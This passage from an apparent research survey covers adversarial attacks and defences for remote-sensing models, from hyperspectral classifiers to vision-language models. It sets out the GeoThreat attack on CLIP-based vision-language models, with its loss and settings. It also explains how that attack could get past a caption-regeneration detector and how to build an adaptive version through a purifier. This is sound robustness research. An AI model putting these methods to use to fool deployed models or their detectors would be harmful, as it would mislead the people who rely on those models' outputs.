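The study tested no defence. Yu and colleagues say that a future test should attack each output separately, once with access to one image and once with access to both, because protecting one part of the model may not protect the final maps.

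Some existing defences could cause new errors in change detection. A diffusion purifier's output varies from run to run, so cleaning the images from the two dates separately might give the same roof a different texture in each, which the model could mistake for a real change. Using the same random noise for both images might reduce the problem. Adversarial training seems easier to adapt, since a designer could attack both images during training and target the final change map, but each step would have to process two images.

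### Hyperspectral classification

A hyperspectral classifier usually labels each pixel from its own spectrum and the pixels around it. With a window of 26 by 26 pixels, changing one pixel can affect the labels of up to 676 pixels. The defender can also use the neighbouring pixels, since a single odd pixel surrounded by meadow is probably meadow too.

Neighbouring spectral bands normally have similar values, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks made the spectra jagged. A defender could look for jagged spectra or smooth them. But Zhang and colleagues also describe two attacks that alter the apparent mix of materials in a pixel instead of changing each band independently. These should leave more natural spectra, so a smoothing filter might not remove the changes.

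The self-attention context network, SACNet, compares each location in the scene with all the others and combines their features, giving more weight to related locations. Xu and colleagues explain that this helps the network resist local perturbations. For example, if a network averages the features of 100 similar pixels and an attacker shifts one of them by 10 units, the average moves by only 0.1. But an attacker who can edit the whole file can shift all 100 in the same direction, which moves the average by the full 10.

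Zhang and colleagues retested SACNet and several other hyperspectral networks with 50-step PGD at 8/255. SSFCN lacks SACNet's whole-scene attention, while S³ANet applies attention across both the image and the bands. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Network | Pavia, ordinary training | Pavia, adversarial training | Houston, ordinary training | Houston, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
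| SSFCN | 13.52 | 23.38 | 12.66 | 31.68 |
| SACNet | 65.01 | 71.48 | 76.84 | 82.49 |
| S³ANet | 78.65 | 86.37 | 71.28 | 79.43 |

The network's design mattered far more than adversarial training in this test. SACNet kept 77% accuracy on Houston without training on any attacked images, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same study kept 34%. SACNet's score calls for caution, because networks with ordinary training seldom withstand 50 steps of PGD at this budget. Its attention layers may be masking the gradient, so AutoAttack would be a better test.

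*Adversarial Defense via Perturbation-Disentanglement in Hyperspectral Image Classification*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues, describes a purifier called perturbation disentanglement. It is trained on two attacked versions of each image, one made with FGSM and one with PGD. One part of the network extracts features that the attacks did not change, and other parts extract the perturbations. A penalty keeps the two kinds of feature statistically independent, and a decoder rebuilds a clean image from the unchanged features. The table gives accuracy in percent with a very large budget of 0.3. The purifier was not trained on Carlini-Wagner images.

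| Scene | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | None | 99.96 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pavia | Adversarial training | 87.22 | 84.90 | 83.46 | 68.49 |
| Pavia | Disentanglement | 96.23 | 93.68 | 90.18 | 66.64 |
| Houston 2018 | None | 93.65 | 2.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Houston 2018 | Adversarial training | 84.79 | 65.60 | 74.69 | 52.47 |
| Houston 2018 | Disentanglement | 82.90 | 71.57 | 73.76 | 52.21 |

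On Pavia, clean accuracy was nine points higher with the purifier than with adversarial training. Shi and colleagues present the purifier mainly as a defence against unknown attacks, but adversarial training did slightly better against Carlini-Wagner on both scenes. When they trained the purifier on PGD and Carlini-Wagner images instead, accuracy under FGSM was only 55.95% on Pavia and 43.27% on Houston. FGSM is the simplest of the three attacks, so the purifier seems to depend heavily on the attacks it was trained on.

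Shi and colleagues also removed most of the spectral detail from each image by reducing it to three principal components, which are weighted sums of all the bands. They attacked these components, whereas a real attacker would alter the original bands. The paper reports no attack computed through the purifier, so the test was grey-box. The best adaptive evidence for hyperspectral images is still Zhang and colleagues' AutoAttack results for adversarially trained networks.

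### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image. Its image encoder turns the image into lists of features, called tokens, which a language model uses to write the answer. Developers often start from a public encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a similar encoder without access to the full model.

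GeoThreat, an attack from July 2026, takes advantage of this. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, choose a target image, such as a car park, and alter another image until five CLIP encoders see it as similar to the target. The attack minimises

L = [1 − cos(z, z_target)] + 0.5 · [1 − average cos(patch, matching target patches)]

The first term compares tokens that summarise the whole images. The second compares tokens for small patches of the altered image with those for related patches of the target, using the half of the patches that matter most for the change. The attack runs for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255 and shuffles blocks of the image at each step to avoid fitting one layout too closely.

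The team asked each model for one-sentence descriptions of the altered image and the target image. A language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, and an attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5. The team used 500 image pairs from UCM and SIRI-WHU, another scene dataset. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Type | UCM image made to look like SIRI-WHU image | SIRI-WHU image made to look like UCM image |
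|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Open | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open | 73.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Commercial | 50.0 | 70.6 |
| GeoChat | Remote sensing | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| TeoChat | Remote sensing | 70.8 | 72.6 |

Unaltered images never met the threshold, so chance similarities don't explain these rates. The next-best attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini 29.6% and 39.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the results may not hold for current commercial models.

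Specialist training in remote sensing gave no clear protection. Fu and colleagues found the two remote-sensing models especially vulnerable when asked to choose a scene category, but InstructBLIP and Qwen were easier to fool in the captioning test.

The GeoThreat paper reports no tests of its attack against any defence. *CAGMC-Defence* lists several defences for vision-language models in general, including one that needs no access to the model's weights. It gives the model's caption to an image generator and checks whether the generated picture resembles the input image. If an altered image of a housing estate gets the caption "a car park", the generator should draw a car park, and the mismatch would raise an alarm.

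GeoThreat might get past this check unchanged. The detector compares the two pictures by their features, and GeoThreat has already made the housing estate's CLIP features resemble those of a car park. A detector that used CLIP could therefore accept the false caption. A detector with a very different encoder would have a better chance of rejecting it, unless an attacker added that encoder to the five.

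### When the user can't retrain the model

Many users of vision-language models have no access to the weights. Others download a foundation model trained on a very large collection of images and adjust only the last layers for their own task. They may lack the data or computing power to retrain the rest.

Such users inherit the weaknesses of the public model. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, made perturbations on networks pretrained on everyday photographs, without knowing what the user's version would classify. Their simplest attack picks one neuron φ in the public network and looks for a single perturbation δ that pushes its activation towards a high value t on many images, by minimising the average of

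(t − φ(x + δ))²

The perturbation also disturbs the user's model if fine-tuning has left that neuron largely unchanged. A stronger version that targets a group of neurons lowered the accuracy of unseen models by 48% on UCM and 60% on AID.

Developers of foundation models for satellite images have published very little about adversarial attacks. *REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of these models' robustness, since earlier work covered only models built for one task. An audit in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that only one model, HyperSIGMA, came with adversarial tests, which used FGSM and PGD. Those tests measure the model's own robustness, not how well an added defence withstands attacks adapted to it.

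The table shows which defences a user could add without retraining the model.

| Defence | Usable without retraining? | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | A provider who has already done it |
| Random resizing | Yes | Control of the input image |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes, with a denoiser | Many queries per image, and answers that fall into categories |
| Detection | Sometimes | Class scores or internal features for some detectors, only the image and answer for others |
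| Purification | Yes | A purifier trained on similar images |
| Masking | Yes | Dozens of queries per image, and answers that fall into categories |

Open models can be made more robust without retraining the whole model. *CAGMC-Defence* describes a method that adversarially trains only the CLIP encoder, so that clean and attacked images produce similar features. A user whose model relies on that encoder could swap in the robust version without changing the language model. Another method optimises the wording of the prompt for robustness and needs little extra computing.

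Simple filters need the least computation, but attackers can plan for them. The artificial fog from Zhuang and colleagues survived JPEG compression and filtering because it consists of broad, smooth patterns, which both mostly preserve. Diffusion purifiers are stronger, but GeoThreat allows perturbations twice as large as the usual 8/255, so after 100 steps a purifier's noise would be about 2.6 times as large as the perturbation instead of 5.1 times. Adding more noise would restore the ratio but remove more of the small objects that users ask about.

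An adaptive version of GeoThreat would also be fairly simple to build. The attacker would put a substitute purifier in front of the five encoders and compute gradients through both, much as PGDTransfer does with classifiers. Researchers should test a purifier for vision-language models against at least this attack before anyone relies on it.
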